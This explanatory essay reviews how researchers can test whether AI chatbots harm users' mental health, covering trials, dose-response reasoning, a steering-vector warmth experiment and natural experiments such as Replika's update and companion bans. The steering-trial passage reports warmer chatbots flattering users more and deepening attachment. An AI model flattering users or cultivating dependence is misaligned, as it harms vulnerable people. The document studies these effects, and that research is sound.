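*Safety Mechanisms and Risk Mitigation in Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots* (Olisaeloka, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 21 studies of chatbots built for mental health. Five excluded people with suicidal thoughts. Only two reported a formal process for monitoring harmful events, and none defined "harmful event". Such a study may therefore report no serious harm because the researchers excluded the people most at risk or did not monitor for harm.

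The trial of Therabot, a therapy chatbot, differed greatly from ordinary chatbot use. Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) reports significant improvements in symptoms among 106 people with depression, anxiety or an eating disorder. But according to Olisaeloka and colleagues, the researchers excluded people with suicidal thoughts, mania or psychosis. Clinicians also supervised all of the chatbot's responses, which does not happen in ordinary use of ChatGPT, and had to step in 13 times to correct problems such as inappropriate medical advice.

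These exclusions are reasonable, because it would be wrong to give a suicidal person a chatbot to find out whether using it leads to their suicide. In *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots*, Diel, Torous and colleagues (2026) found no randomised trials among 119 publications on such harms, and said that such trials are often not ethically feasible.

However, researchers can study a suspected danger by removing it for randomly chosen users, as Zhao and colleagues did, or by offering some existing users a version with stronger safeguards. But removing a chatbot isn't always safe. Diel and colleagues cite interviews with users of a companion app that shut down, some of whom compared the loss to the death of a loved one. A trial with vulnerable people should probably compare the usual chatbot with a safer one, and would need clinical support and clear rules for stopping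 early.

### Staged releases as trials

AI companies have enough users to run large enough trials. A company could, for example, give a new model to one random group of users four weeks before another. The table shows how many users each group would need for an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference in suicides, again assuming a rate of 14 per 100,000 a year.

| Increase in suicide risk | People per group over a year | Users per group over four weeks |
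|---|---|---|
| 100% | 168,000 | 2.2 million |
| 50% | 560,000 | 7.3 million |
| 10% | 11.8 million | 153 million |

On a service with a billion users, a test to detect a doubling of the risk would involve less than half a percent of users, while a test to detect a 10 percent increase would involve almost a third. Both figures hold only if the new model affects the risk immediately, so a test with a four-week delay would miss any harm that takes months to develop.

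Public health researchers already study suicide with stepped-wedge trials, in which different places start a programme at different times, normally in random order. *A regional systems intervention for suicide prevention in the Netherlands (SUPREMOCOL)* describes such a trial in Noord-Brabant, a province where 365 people died by suicide in 2017. The researchers calculated that they would need at least 184 suicides a year to detect a 20 percent difference. They could count deaths from official statistics, whereas an AI company would have to link its accounts to death registers.

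A company could get an answer sooner by comparing how many users in each group show signs of a crisis. If 0.15 percent of users express suicidal plans or intent in a week, as OpenAI estimated, about 1.1 million users per group would be enough to detect a 10 percent increase within a week. The classifier would still make mistakes, but random assignment would spread them evenly between the groups unless the new model changed how people talked. For example, a safer model that asked worried users directly about suicide could prompt more of them to disclose their plans, and so look more dangerous than the old one.

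The order of release would also have to be random. If paying subscribers or people in one country got the new model first, the groups would differ in other ways from the start. The trial would compare the new model only with the old one, not with having no chatbot.

Such a trial would be easiest to justify when the company had no good reason to think that either model was more dangerous. If it already had evidence that the old model was harming people, it shouldn't keep a random half of its users on that model to get a cleaner comparison. The company would also need to give outside researchers access to the results and commit to publishing them, since a company that found a higher death rate would have an obvious reason not to report it.

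## Does more exposure mean more harm?

A trial with two groups can show that chatbots make people worse off, but not whether the harm grows with use. If it does, the heaviest users should fare worst, and cutting back should help. In the four-week trial by Fang and colleagues, the heaviest users did fare worst. But participants chose how much to use ChatGPT, so this result has the same weaknesses as a survey.

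### Why a gradient counts as evidence

In *The Environment and Disease*, the British statistician Austin Bradford Hill (1965) suggested nine things to consider before calling a link causal. He asked how strong the link is, whether different kinds of study find it, and whether it is specific to one exposure and one disease. He also asked whether the exposure came first, whether more of it brings more disease, and whether removing it helps. Finally, he asked whether a causal explanation is biologically plausible, fits existing knowledge of the disease and resembles other known cases. As Shimonovich, Pearce and colleagues (2020) point out in *Assessing causality in epidemiology*, Hill called these "viewpoints" and did not want them used as a checklist.

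Hill's example of a dose-response relationship was smoking, since deaths from lung cancer rise in a straight line with the number of cigarettes smoked per day. City air could explain this pattern only if heavier smokers also breathed worse air. GRADE, a widely used system for rating medical evidence, therefore rates observational studies higher if they find such a gradient.

Shimonovich and colleagues think gradients may deserve less weight than they usually get, because confounding can easily produce them. Reverse causation can also produce them. Suppose that chatbots have no effect on distress, but distressed people talk to them for longer. In this invented example, 3,000 people have distress scores of 4, 8 or 12.

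| Daily use | People scoring 4 | People scoring 8 | People scoring 12 | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 600 | 300 | 100 | 6 |
| 30 minutes | 300 | 400 | 300 | 8 |
| 50 minutes | 100 | 300 | 600 | 10 |

If distress leads people to use chatbots more, average distress scores could rise by one point for every extra ten minutes of use, even if nobody's score would change if they stopped. That would be as straight a line as the one Hill described between smoking and lung cancer, but the same explanation doesn't work for smoking, because early lung cancer doesn't make people smoke more.

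The lack of a gradient doesn't rule out a cause either. *The Bradford Hill considerations on causality* gives the example of inhaled steroids for asthma, which presumably improve lung function although studies have found no dose-response relationship. This could happen if the lowest dose already has the full effect.

### What a dose of chatbot could be

Exposure to chatbots is harder to measure than exposure to cigarettes. The simplest measures are messages and minutes. Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, chose minutes because people who type may put several questions into one message, while people who speak tend to ask them one at a time. Researchers can also count months of use. In Zhao and colleagues' trial of giving up AI, how long participants had been using AI mattered, but their daily minutes did not.

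The dose could also depend on what people talk about. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, analysed a 28-day study of 981 people, apparently the same trial that Fang and colleagues ran. Daily conversations made participants more inclined to take personal matters to an AI and less inclined to take them to a human, but only when the conversations turned personal. By this measure, someone who spends hours a day debugging code may get a smaller dose than someone who spends ten minutes discussing a failing marriage.

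Emotional conversations are concentrated among a small number of people. Phang and colleagues, most of whom also worked on the trial, ran automated classifiers over more than 3 million ChatGPT conversations to look for signs of loneliness, affection, dependence and similar states. They looked most closely at about 6,000 heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode. Most of these people rarely or never triggered most of the classifiers, but a small number did so in more than half of their conversations.

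The same research shows how people's choices can be mistaken for an effect of the chatbot. In a sample of 398,707 ordinary conversations, most of the classifiers detected emotional signs three to ten times as often in voice conversations as in typed ones. But in the trial, which assigned voice at random, Phang and colleagues found no clear evidence that talking aloud made people more emotional. They think people who want an emotional conversation tend to choose voice. Such people may well choose longer conversations too.

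### When people choose their own dose

Fang and colleagues gave participants ChatGPT accounts and asked them to use the chatbot for at least five minutes a day. They randomly assigned each person to one of three modes (text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice) and one of three topic conditions (personal, practical or no set topic), which made nine groups. They measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use, meaning use that resembles a compulsion.

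In the October 2025 version of the paper, neither the type of chatbot nor the topic had a significant effect on any of the four outcomes. These are the comparisons that the random assignment supports. With about 327 people for each type of chatbot, a simple comparison of final scores would usually miss a difference of 0.1 standard deviations, so small effects are still possible. Only 981 of the 2,539 people recruited completed the study, and those who left may have reacted differently.

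An earlier analysis, which Phang and colleagues summarise, was more favourable to voice. Among people who had used ChatGPT for the same amount of time, those with a voice chatbot were less lonely and less dependent than those who typed. But adjusting for time can undo the benefit of random assignment, because participants chose how long to chat after they knew which chatbot they had. If an engaging voice persuaded contented people to chat for an hour, while only lonely people typed for an hour, comparing hour-long users would make voice seem to reduce loneliness. The engaging voice with no set topic was the most common condition among the heaviest tenth of users, so it may well have affected how long people talked.

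The link between heavy use and worse outcomes also comes from data in which participants chose how long to use the chatbot. When Phang and colleagues sorted participants into ten groups by total use, the heaviest users had become more dependent and were socialising less than at the start. The correlation between time and the change in socialising was −0.22, so time accounts for about 5 percent of the variation in that change. The link with problematic use is partly circular, because people who struggle to put a chatbot down will spend longer on it.

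Reverse causation was present but weak. People who socialised less at the start went on to use ChatGPT slightly more (a correlation of −0.09). But this can't explain why heavy users came to socialise less, because people who started with low socialising scores tended to improve a little. Extreme scores usually drift back towards the average when measured again (regression to the mean). Heavier use also predicted less socialising after Fang and colleagues adjusted for starting scores.

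Events during the month, such as a breakup, are a more likely alternative explanation because they could both reduce socialising and increase chatbot use. The gradient therefore justifies studying heavy users, but it is a poor basis for telling them that cutting back will improve their social lives.

### When chance chooses the dose

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, solved this problem for a different kind of dose. They varied how strongly a chatbot's replies sought a relationship with the user, for example through jokes, displays of emotion, claims of personal experience and signs of interest in the user. Such replies are called "warm" here, and businesslike ones "cold".

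A language model converts text into long lists of numbers, called activations, and transforms them layer by layer before it produces the next word. Kirk and colleagues altered these numbers directly. They first had several language models generate thousands of example conversations, each with a warm reply and a cold one. They then used these pairs to train a steering vector, which is another list of numbers. Adding it to the activations at one layer of Llama-3.1-70B, an open model from Meta, made warm replies more likely, and subtracting it made cold ones more likely. A multiplier, λ, set the strength:

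steered activations = original activations + λ × steering vector

At λ = 0 the model behaves as usual. At +1 the researchers added one full copy of the vector, and at −1 they subtracted one. They used five doses: −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1. In a first check with 297 people, ratings of the chatbot's warmth rose linearly with λ, while ratings of its coherence changed little.

The researchers steered the model with a vector rather than simply instructing it to be friendly or formal, because participants could have changed their own dose by asking an instructed model for something else. When the researchers simulated such requests, models that had only been given instructions shifted by about four points on a ten-point scale, while steered models shifted by less than a quarter of a point. However, warmer versions also flattered users much more, so the trial can't separate the effects of warmth and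 flattery.

In the main trial, 2,028 British adults talked to one version of the chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The trial also randomized whether they discussed their own lives or government policy, and whether the chatbot remembered earlier conversations. In a second trial, 1,506 people had a single session and answered a follow-up survey about a month later. People were not randomly assigned to one trial or the other, so comparisons between the trials are weaker than comparisons within them.

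The table compares people who had the two warm versions (0.5 and 1) with people who had the two cold ones (−0.5 and −1) in the four-week trial. Points are on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Outcome | Warm minus cold |
|---|---|
| How engaging the chatbot was | +7.4 points |
| How likeable it was | +5.4 points |
| How helpful it was | No significant difference |
| Feeling that it understood them | +10.3 points |
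| Sadness when the week's conversations ended | +6.0 points |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 points |
| Emotional health (mood, anxiety, well-being) | 0.00 standard deviations (−0.05 to 0.05) |
| Social health (loneliness, social ties) | +0.04 standard deviations (−0.02 to 0.10) |

Kirk and colleagues call the sadness "separation distress", a rather strong name for agreement with one statement about feeling sad that the week's conversations were over. But the effect is real, and the study randomly assigned the dose.

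People liked the chatbot most, and grew most attached to it, at a λ of about 0.5. Both effects were weaker at 1. *The Bradford Hill considerations on causality* notes that Hill favoured straight lines, and that a curve that changes direction needs a more complicated explanation. In a survey, part of such a curve might be causal and part might come from confounding, but random assignment makes confounding unlikely here. Kirk and colleagues suggest that extreme warmth puts people off in the same way as a robot that looks almost human. This is plausible, but they did not test it.

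With only five doses, the data can't distinguish a peak at 0.5 from one at 0.4 or 0.7. The peak's position matters because the researchers estimate that the typical model released in 2025 was about as warm as their chatbot at 0.28, and that models have been getting warmer. If so, slightly warmer models would make people more attached.

### Wanting it more and liking it less

The appeal of the warm versions faded. People found them 11 points more engaging than the cold ones in the first session but only 4 points more engaging by the twentieth, partly because they had come to find the cold versions more engaging. End-of-week sadness, however, rose by about 1.9 points a week on average, and faster with warmer versions.

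Kirk and colleagues compare this pattern to addiction, in which people can want something more while enjoying it less. However, most of the rise in sadness came in the final week, when participants were about to lose the chatbot, so some of it may be the ordinary sadness of something ending.

They also looked for the pattern in individuals, and found that 23 percent of participants wanted the chatbot more over the month while liking it less. They report that for every 23 people given a warm version instead of a cold one, one more person fitted this "dependency" profile. This figure is called the number needed to harm, and it is 1 divided by the difference in risk:

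1 ÷ 23 ≈ 0.043, or about 4 extra people in every 100

The number needed to harm was 11 for people who discussed their own lives with a warm version of the chatbot, compared with people who discussed policy with a cold one. That is about 9 extra people harmed in every 100.

These figures are less alarming than they sound. The researchers sorted people by whether each trend went up or down, so even a slight rise in sadness and a slight fall in enjoyment counted. Enjoyment of the warm versions also had further to fall because it started so high. A person could fit the profile and still enjoy the chatbot more in the last week than someone with a cold version did. The "harm" in "number needed to harm" therefore means this pair of trends, not a diagnosis or a loss of health.

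The health results are more reassuring. The interval for emotional health rules out an average effect of warmth larger than about 0.05 standard deviations in either direction, which is half the size of the drop in loneliness that Zhao and colleagues found when people gave up AI. Both groups were using a chatbot, though, so this is evidence about the effect of warmth, not of chatbot use in general. Warm versions lifted people's mood slightly right after a conversation, but this benefit also shrank over the month.

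People who discussed their own lives with the chatbot ended the month with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed policy (0.06 standard deviations, interval 0.01 to 0.11). Compared with people in the other trial who had talked to the chatbot only once, they were no worse off, while the policy group was better off. Kirk and colleagues therefore suggest that emotional conversations used up time that people could have spent on something better. This explanation is possible, but it depends on comparing the two trials. The interval for the policy group's gain (0.08 to 0.25) is also not centred on the estimate of 0.09, so at least one of those numbers is probably a misprint.

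### Why a limit on hours could miss the problem

More warmth does not always mean more harm. Cutting a very warm chatbot's warmth setting (λ) from 1 to 0.5 would probably make its users more attached, even though it halves the dose. A trial that tested only the two extremes would also miss the peak between them. If average sadness were 40 at λ = −1, 50 at 0.5 and 44 at 1, such a trial would find a difference of 4 points and miss the 10-point difference between −1 and 0.5.

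A simple limit on hours also leaves the way a chatbot talks unchanged. Everyone in the four-week trial had the same short daily sessions, yet the warm and cold groups differed by 6 points in how sad they felt when the week's conversations ended. A cap of one hour a day would not have shortened any of these conversations. Regulators who want to reduce attachment would probably do better to focus on the chatbot's conversational style than on time spent using it.

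Long sessions could still do harm by cutting into sleep, as may have happened to the 13-year-old girl in London. This trial can't rule that out, because nobody in it talked to the chatbot for three hours a night. Neither trial assigned people to different amounts of time, so the effect of hours could be linear, nonlinear or absent.

Even a smooth dose-response line for a population would not show that each person gets gradually worse with more use. *Applying the Bradford Hill criteria in the 21st century* notes that most dose-response curves are not straight, and that differences in individual susceptibility can make them hard to describe. Suppose that among 1,000 people, ten become ill if they use a chatbot for more than half an hour a day, another ten if they use it for more than an hour, and another ten for each further half-hour. The number of ill people rises steadily with use, but each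 of them has a sharp threshold and most people have none. A two-hour limit would not protect the thirty most sensitive people, and would needlessly restrict almost everyone else.

### Testing for thresholds and vulnerable groups

To find a threshold in hours, researchers would have to randomise how long people use chatbots. They could recruit heavy users and randomly assign them to carry on as usual or to accept a daily cap of two hours, one hour, 30 minutes or ten minutes. Like Zhao and colleagues' trial, this one would only reduce exposure. It would need several caps because a straight line fits any two points, so a trial with only two groups couldn't reveal a threshold. If the threshold were one hour, people with caps of ten, 30 and 60 minutes should fare about equally well, and those allowed more time should fare worse.

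Some participants would ignore their caps or switch to another chatbot. Researchers should still compare people by assigned cap, since regrouping them by actual use would bring back the problem in Fang and colleagues' gradient. They could also give half of each group a less warm chatbot, to test whether warmth makes an hour of use more harmful.

Vulnerable groups are harder to study because they are small. Suppose a tenth of participants have a history of depression. To test whether chatbots affect that group differently from everyone else, researchers would need about eleven times as many people as they would to detect an overall effect of the same size. If they recruited equal numbers of people with and without such a history, they would need only about four times as many as for the overall effect.

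Researchers should also name the groups they will compare before they see any results. Fang and colleagues compared people by their starting scores and found that those who were already emotionally dependent on chatbots became less dependent with the engaging voice than with text. This is surprising, since an engaging voice might seem most dangerous for these people. The finding could be true, but the researchers examined several starting traits and several outcomes, so some combination was likely to look striking by chance. A new trial that recruited dependent users and tested only this comparison could settle whether the finding holds.

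## Natural experiments

Researchers can't ethically take a companion chatbot away from people who depend on it just to see how they cope. But companies and governments sometimes do so for commercial or legal reasons, and researchers can then study what happens to the users. This is a natural experiment, an outside event that changes some people's exposure for reasons unrelated to their health. Because the event doesn't affect people at random, researchers still need a way to estimate what would have happened without it.

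### Subtracting one change from another

Suppose a country bans companion chatbots for people under 18, and researchers survey teenagers before and after the ban. These figures are invented.

| Share with probable depression | Before the ban | After the ban | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 16 and 17 (banned) | 10% | 12% | +2 points |
| Aged 18 and 19 (not banned) | 20% | 23% | +3 points |

Someone who looked only at the top row would conclude that the ban had made teenagers more depressed. Someone who looked only at the "after" column would credit the ban with an 11-point gap, most of which existed already. Difference-in-differences avoids both mistakes by subtracting one group's change from the other's:

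2 − 3 = −1 percentage point

The assumption is that without a ban, depression in the younger group would have risen by 3 points, as it did in the older group. On that basis it would have reached 13 percent, so the ban reduced it by one point.

This comparison works only if outcomes in both groups would have changed by the same amount without the ban. Researchers can't test that assumption directly, but they can check whether outcomes changed similarly in earlier years, which would make it more plausible. Even then, if 17-year-olds faced a new exam in the same year as the ban, the comparison would mix the exam's effect with the ban's.

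The answer also depends on whether "parallel" means that both groups' rates would have risen by the same number of points or by the same percentage. Depression in the older group rose by 3 points, which is 15 percent of its starting level. Without the ban, the younger group's rate would have reached 13 percent if it had also risen by 3 points, but 11.5 percent if it had risen by 15 percent. The actual figure was 12 percent, so the ban seems to have reduced depression by one point under the first assumption and increased it by half a point under the second. The data can't show which assumption is right.

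This problem is worst when the groups start far apart. In *thefacebook and mental health trends*, Eckles (2023) argues that a comparison is most credible when the two groups already look alike before the event, because the result then depends less on subtracting their initial difference.

### Facebook's arrival at American colleges

The best-known natural experiment on a social technology uses Facebook's early expansion. The site opened at Harvard in February 2004 and reached other colleges in stages over the next two and a half years. Students needed an email address from a participating college to join, so students at other colleges could not sign up early.

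In *Social Media and Mental Health* (2022), Braghieri, Levy and Makarin combined the dates Facebook arrived at colleges with more than 430,000 responses to a national survey of student health. They compared the change in mental health at colleges that had just received Facebook with the change over the same period at colleges whose access had not changed. Facebook's arrival worsened an index of poor mental health by 0.085 standard deviations (the standard error implies an interval of about 0.02 to 0.15). They estimate that this is equivalent to a rise from 25 to 27 percent in the share of students with depression.

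Before Facebook arrived, mental health trends did not visibly diverge between the groups of colleges. Braghieri and colleagues also compared students at the same college in the same survey who had been exposed to Facebook for different lengths of time, depending on when they enrolled. This comparison does not rely on parallel trends across colleges. Students with longer exposure tended to have worse mental health.

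Eckles, who has worked for Facebook and Twitter, is not convinced. Facebook went to elite universities first and to many community colleges last, and students at the earliest colleges already had worse mental health, by about as much as the estimated effect of Facebook. The result is statistically significant only if the analysis includes both the first and last groups of colleges. Without the first group, the estimate falls to 0.059, with a standard error of 0.040. The comparison therefore depends heavily on the assumption that, without Facebook, students' mental health would have changed by the same amount at places like Harvard as at community colleges.

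Braghieri and colleagues replied that leaving out the first group could make the average effect look too small, since those students had the longest exposure and may have been more vulnerable. That is reasonable, but greater vulnerability is also a reason to doubt that their mental health would have followed the same trend as other students' without Facebook. The study is weaker evidence about the exact size of the effect, but it is still good evidence that early Facebook did some harm, especially because of its comparison within colleges, which Eckles did not examine.

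By late 2005 about 85 percent of students at colleges with access had a profile, so the study's estimate also includes any effect on students of their friends joining. Trials that ask scattered individuals to give up a technology can miss such effects. Chatbots may have similar indirect effects. If half of a student's friends start asking ChatGPT for advice, the student may get fewer calls, even if he or she doesn't use it.

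The arrival of ChatGPT would be much harder to study, because OpenAI released it to most of the world at once in November 2022, leaving no large group of similar people still waiting for access. American state laws on companion chatbots take effect on different dates, so they may provide a better comparison.

### A television series and a rising trend

When an event reaches everyone at once, researchers often use an interrupted time series. They project the earlier trend forward and treat any later departure from it as the event's effect. The result depends on the projection, as a dispute over the Netflix series *13 Reasons Why* shows.

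The Netflix series *13 Reasons Why*, about a teenage girl's suicide, came out at the end of March 2017. In 2019 Jeffrey Bridge and his colleagues reported that more Americans aged 10 to 17 died by suicide after its release than they had forecast from earlier months. The excess was confined to boys and seemed to last for the rest of the year.

Romer (2020), in *Reanalysis of the Bridge et al. study of suicide*, analysed the same monthly figures and reached a different conclusion. Youth suicide had been rising for years, and among boys the rise was getting steeper. After adjusting for this curved trend and for the correlation between neighbouring months, he still found an increase among boys in April, but it was no larger than the increase in March, before the series came out. He found no increase for April, May and June combined.

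Fitting a straight line to a curved trend can create a false effect. Suppose deaths in four successive years are 100, 102, 106 and 112, with each increase two larger than the last. If nothing unusual happens, there will be 120 deaths in the fifth year. The straight line that best fits the first four figures predicts 115. A researcher who used it would find five excess deaths and might attribute them to whatever had happened that year.

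Bridge, Greenhouse and colleagues (2020) replied in *Formal Comment* that they had allowed for both the long-term trend and the seasons, and that Romer had ignored the seasons. They pointed out that he had reproduced their April increase. As for March, Netflix was already showing trailers to young people that month. They also argued that boys could identify with the main character, and that a boy in the series attempts suicide too.

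Romer (2020) answered in *Reanalysis of the effects of "13 Reasons Why"* that Bridge and colleagues' forecasting method allowed only for linear trends. He doubted that trailers could do as much harm as the series itself, and cited a study that found no noticeable rise in suicide-related Google searches until about a week after the release. He also noted that Bridge and colleagues had originally expected the series to affect girls most.

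Romer's argument is stronger for the later months, when a steepening trend could easily look like a lasting effect. April is harder to judge. Another team, which included people up to age 19, found an increase in both sexes, and *Systematic review and meta-analyses of suicidal outcomes following fictional portrayals of suicide* rated that study at only moderate risk of bias. Weekly figures might settle this by showing whether the March rise had faded before the series came out.

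Youth suicide figures were already changing before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, so anyone comparing the figures before and after must estimate how the earlier trend would have continued. Different reasonable estimates could produce an increase, a decrease or no effect.

### Replika's change of character

One natural experiment on chatbots began on 3 February 2023, when Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could reach sexual content. The company responded by removing erotic roleplay for users everywhere. Companions that had flirted with their users for months now answered, "let's change the subject". In late March the company let people who had joined before February restore the old version.

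De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*, collected 12,793 posts from Replika forums on Reddit in January and February 2023. They searched the posts for a list of phrases about mental health, such as "I feel alone".

| | Before the update | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| All posts | 3,072 | 9,721 |
| Posts that mention mental health problems | 4 (0.13%) | 63 (0.65%) |
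| Posts that mention a refund | 3 (0.10%) | 321 (3.30%) |

The share of posts about mental health rose fivefold. Because the earlier period had only four such posts, the true increase could plausibly be anywhere from about twofold to fourteenfold, allowing only for chance. The uncertainty is greater if some people posted repeatedly.

The researchers used a form of difference-in-differences only for the general tone of the posts. The share of negative posts rose by 11 percentage points after 3 February 2023, whereas it had fallen by 1 point around the same date in 2022. It also fell after an unrelated Replika update in June 2023. These comparisons make it very unlikely that the anger was seasonal or a routine response to updates. The mental-health figures are a simple before-and-after count with no such comparison.

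The update still seems likely to have contributed to the distress, because the change was sudden and users named it as the cause. Of 100 posts the researchers read about serious problems such as depression, 34 explicitly described the writer's own or others' struggles with mental health, and 32 blamed changes in Replika. These 100 posts can't all be among the 67 in the table, so the two counts measure different things.

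The figures are much weaker evidence of how many people the update harmed. Daily posts quadrupled, and many of the new ones came from people who wanted refunds, so the mix of people posting may have changed. Moderators had also begun posting links to suicide prevention hotlines, which could have prompted others to discuss suicide. The 63 posts came from at most 63 people, on a service that then had about 2.5 million active users.

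De Freitas and colleagues acknowledge that this part of their research is correlational, but they write in their abstract that the update "triggered" worse mental health. It probably did for some users, but these data can't show how many became ill or how long their distress lasted.

### Replika users and their matches

Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions*, studied the start of companion use rather than its interruption. They identified Reddit users who had written phrases such as "my Replika", and took each user's first post in a Replika forum as the start of use. They compared each user's posts from the year before that date and the year after.

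The researchers matched 1,984 of these Replika users with three other groups: people who posted in forums about chatbots such as ChatGPT, people who posted about voice assistants such as Alexa, and people from forums about films and cute animals. Software flagged posts whose language resembled that of posts in forums about loneliness, depression or suicide. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more the share of flagged posts rose among Replika users than in each comparison group.

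| Language of | Compared with chatbot users | Compared with voice assistant users | Compared with other Reddit users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suicidal thoughts | +1.39 | +0.95 | +0.61 |
| Loneliness | +0.58 | +0.58 | +0.44 |
| Depression | +1.28 | +1.83 | +1.67 |

All nine differences are statistically significant. The agreement between the three comparisons makes chance an unlikely explanation, but there are several others.

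The researchers collected people's entire Reddit histories and used each person's first post in a Replika forum as the start date, so posts from those forums appear only in the year after it. People who describe their relationship with a companion are likely to write about being alone, whether or not they have become lonelier, while people who join a ChatGPT forum may write about code. The classifiers were about 90 percent accurate in tests, so a change of topic could easily alter how many posts they flagged by mistake, and the differences here are around one post in a hundred. Repeating the analysis without posts from Replika forums would show how much of the increase comes from the change of topic.

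Another difficulty is that the search for Replika users began with posts from January 2023, just before the company removed erotic roleplay. Some people may have joined the forums that February because they were upset about the change. The study would then count their first post as the start of use, even though they had already used their companion for months and were reacting to its loss.

### Whether matching on past posts removes confounding

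Yuan and colleagues matched people on how often they posted, which words they used and how much distress their earlier posts expressed. This removes some confounding, because someone who had written about depression for a year is no longer compared with someone who had posted cheerfully about films. Difference-in-differences then removes the influence of a person's other stable characteristics, provided their effect on the person's posts is also constant.

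Neither step accounts for a very recent event, such as a breakup the day before someone downloads Replika. This is probably a problem, because people the same researchers interviewed often said they had turned to companions during periods of loneliness, grief or relationship breakdown, according to HIIT's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time*.

Matching can introduce bias through regression to the mean. If Replika users are usually lonelier than film fans, those who match film fans on last year's posts may have been less lonely than usual that year. If they then returned to their usual level of loneliness, the change would look like harm from Replika.

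The researchers compared smoothed graphs by eye to check that the groups had moved in parallel beforehand. Smoothing could hide a sharp change in the last few weeks before someone joined, which is when a breakup would matter most. The graphs also used a logarithmic scale, on which equal distances represent equal percentage changes, while the main analysis subtracted absolute changes. In the ban example, switching between percentage and absolute changes reversed the answer.

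HIIT, a Helsinki research institute that helped fund the work, calls it "one of the first causal, long-term examinations" of companions and mental health, but Yuan and colleagues say their study cannot establish true causality. The result adds a little to the survey evidence that people who turn to chatbots for company often fare worse, but not much to the case that chatbots are the reason. It is best treated as a reason to run a better study of new companion users.

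Both Reddit studies also infer users' mental health from their posts. A post can be a joke, a complaint or a request for help, and someone who starts writing about suicidal thoughts may be no worse than before. If a companion made people more comfortable disclosing distress, their posts would look worse even if they felt better. The studies could also miss harm, because people who become severely ill may stop posting. Researchers could estimate the size of these errors by comparing posts with regular PHQ-9 scores from a sample of consenting users.

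### Comparisons that recent events allow

Several more recent events could support stronger studies, if researchers can get data on the people affected.

| Event | Comparison | Outcome data needed | Main threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Character.AI's ban on open-ended chat for minors | Users just under 18 with users just over 18 | Repeated surveys of users, or health records with dates of birth | Other things change at 18, and some minors lie about their age |
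| China's companion rules | People who used companions with people who used the same apps only for practical help | Surveys from before the rules, or clinic records linked to app use | Users knew the change was coming and could move to other apps |
| Retirement of a chatbot model | People who mostly used the old model with people who mostly used another | Mood surveys and company data on signs of crisis | People who prefer the old model may be more attached to it for other reasons |
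| A chatbot outage | The hours of the outage with the same hours in other weeks | Hourly contacts with crisis lines and emergency departments | Outages are short, and may coincide with heavy demand |

Character.AI stopped minors from holding open-ended conversations in November 2025. Researchers could study the ban's effects using regression discontinuity, which compares people just on either side of a cut-off. A user one month short of 18 is probably very similar to one who turned 18 a month ago, but only the older one kept access. If loneliness changes smoothly with age except for a sudden jump at 18, the ban may have caused the jump.

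But outcomes can also jump at 18 without a ban, because at about that age people finish school, move to adult mental health services and, in many countries, become able to buy alcohol legally. Researchers could combine regression discontinuity with difference-in-differences by measuring the jump at 18 in the year before the ban and subtracting it from the jump afterwards.

A study of users within a narrow age range also can't detect effects that take a year to appear, because a user one month short of 18 loses access for only a month. Researchers could compare 16-year-olds with 19-year-olds instead, but they would again have to assume that two rather different groups would have followed parallel trends without the restriction.

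Data from the company would let researchers detect an effect of the ban with far fewer participants. Suppose the ban changed loneliness among Character.AI users by 0.1 standard deviations. A simple comparison would need about 1,600 users in each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting the change. In a general survey where only 5 percent of teenagers had used Character.AI, the average effect would shrink to 0.005 standard deviations, and researchers would need about 630,000 teenagers in each group. A national survey could therefore show no change even if the ban had helped or harmed many users.

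China's rules affected far more people. They took effect on 15 July 2026 and ban services that "induce emotional dependence or harm real-life relationships", according to Sixth Tone's *China's Chatbot Users Are Grieving the Loss of Their AI Partners*. That day, Alibaba and ByteDance removed the companion features from Qwen and Doubao, two of the country's biggest chatbots. Doubao had 382 million monthly users in June, though nobody outside the company seems to know how many had a companion. Qwen's companions disappeared immediately, while ByteDance gave Doubao users until 15 October to move theirs to a sister app. Comparing the two groups of users could show whether being able to move a companion makes the change easier, if the groups were otherwise alike.

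Any baseline should come from before April, when the government issued the rules. One user told Sixth Tone that she was already "very worried and scared" in May, so a baseline survey from June would miss some of the distress. Many users also looked for replacements, including one who paid another platform to recreate the companion she had lost. Researchers should therefore ask what people used afterwards, because some may have lost a particular character but kept using companions.

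Model retirements happen more often. In August 2025 OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5, but users complained and it restored the model for paying subscribers within days. OpenAI could compare how users who had relied on GPT-4o fared with how other users fared. Its crisis classifier might work differently on conversations with GPT-5, so it should check the result against surveys, whose questions stay the same.

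Chatbot outages are rarely connected with users' mental health, so confounding is less of a worry, but they last hours rather than months. *AI Downtime as Digital Disruption* (2026) examines Reddit discussions of ChatGPT's worldwide outage in December 2024 and describes frustration, humour and anxiety among users, but it can't show how common those reactions were. Counts of calls to crisis lines would be more useful, because they would show whether people in distress turn to a human when ChatGPT is down. An increase in calls wouldn't necessarily mean that the outage had harmed anyone, since some callers might have talked to ChatGPT instead if it had been working.

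### Losing a companion is not the opposite of using one

Most of these events take something away from people who already have it. Distress after a shutdown doesn't show whether the companion had been good or bad for its users. Heavy drinkers can become dangerously ill if they stop suddenly, even though heavy drinking is harmful, and people also grieve for friends who were good for them.

Suppose a group's average distress, on an invented scale, goes through these stages.

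| Stage | Average distress |
|---|---|
| If they had never used a companion | 50 |
| While using one | 55 |
| Just after losing it | 65 |
| A year after losing it | 51 |

Here the companion raises distress by 5 points. Researchers who studied the weeks around the shutdown would find that distress rose by 10 points when the companion disappeared, and might conclude that it had been protecting people. If they waited a year, they would find a fall of 4 points. But if the companion had been helpful, with distress of 45 during use, the shutdown could still have pushed distress up to 65, so researchers can't tell from the immediate reaction whether the companion had been helping or harming.

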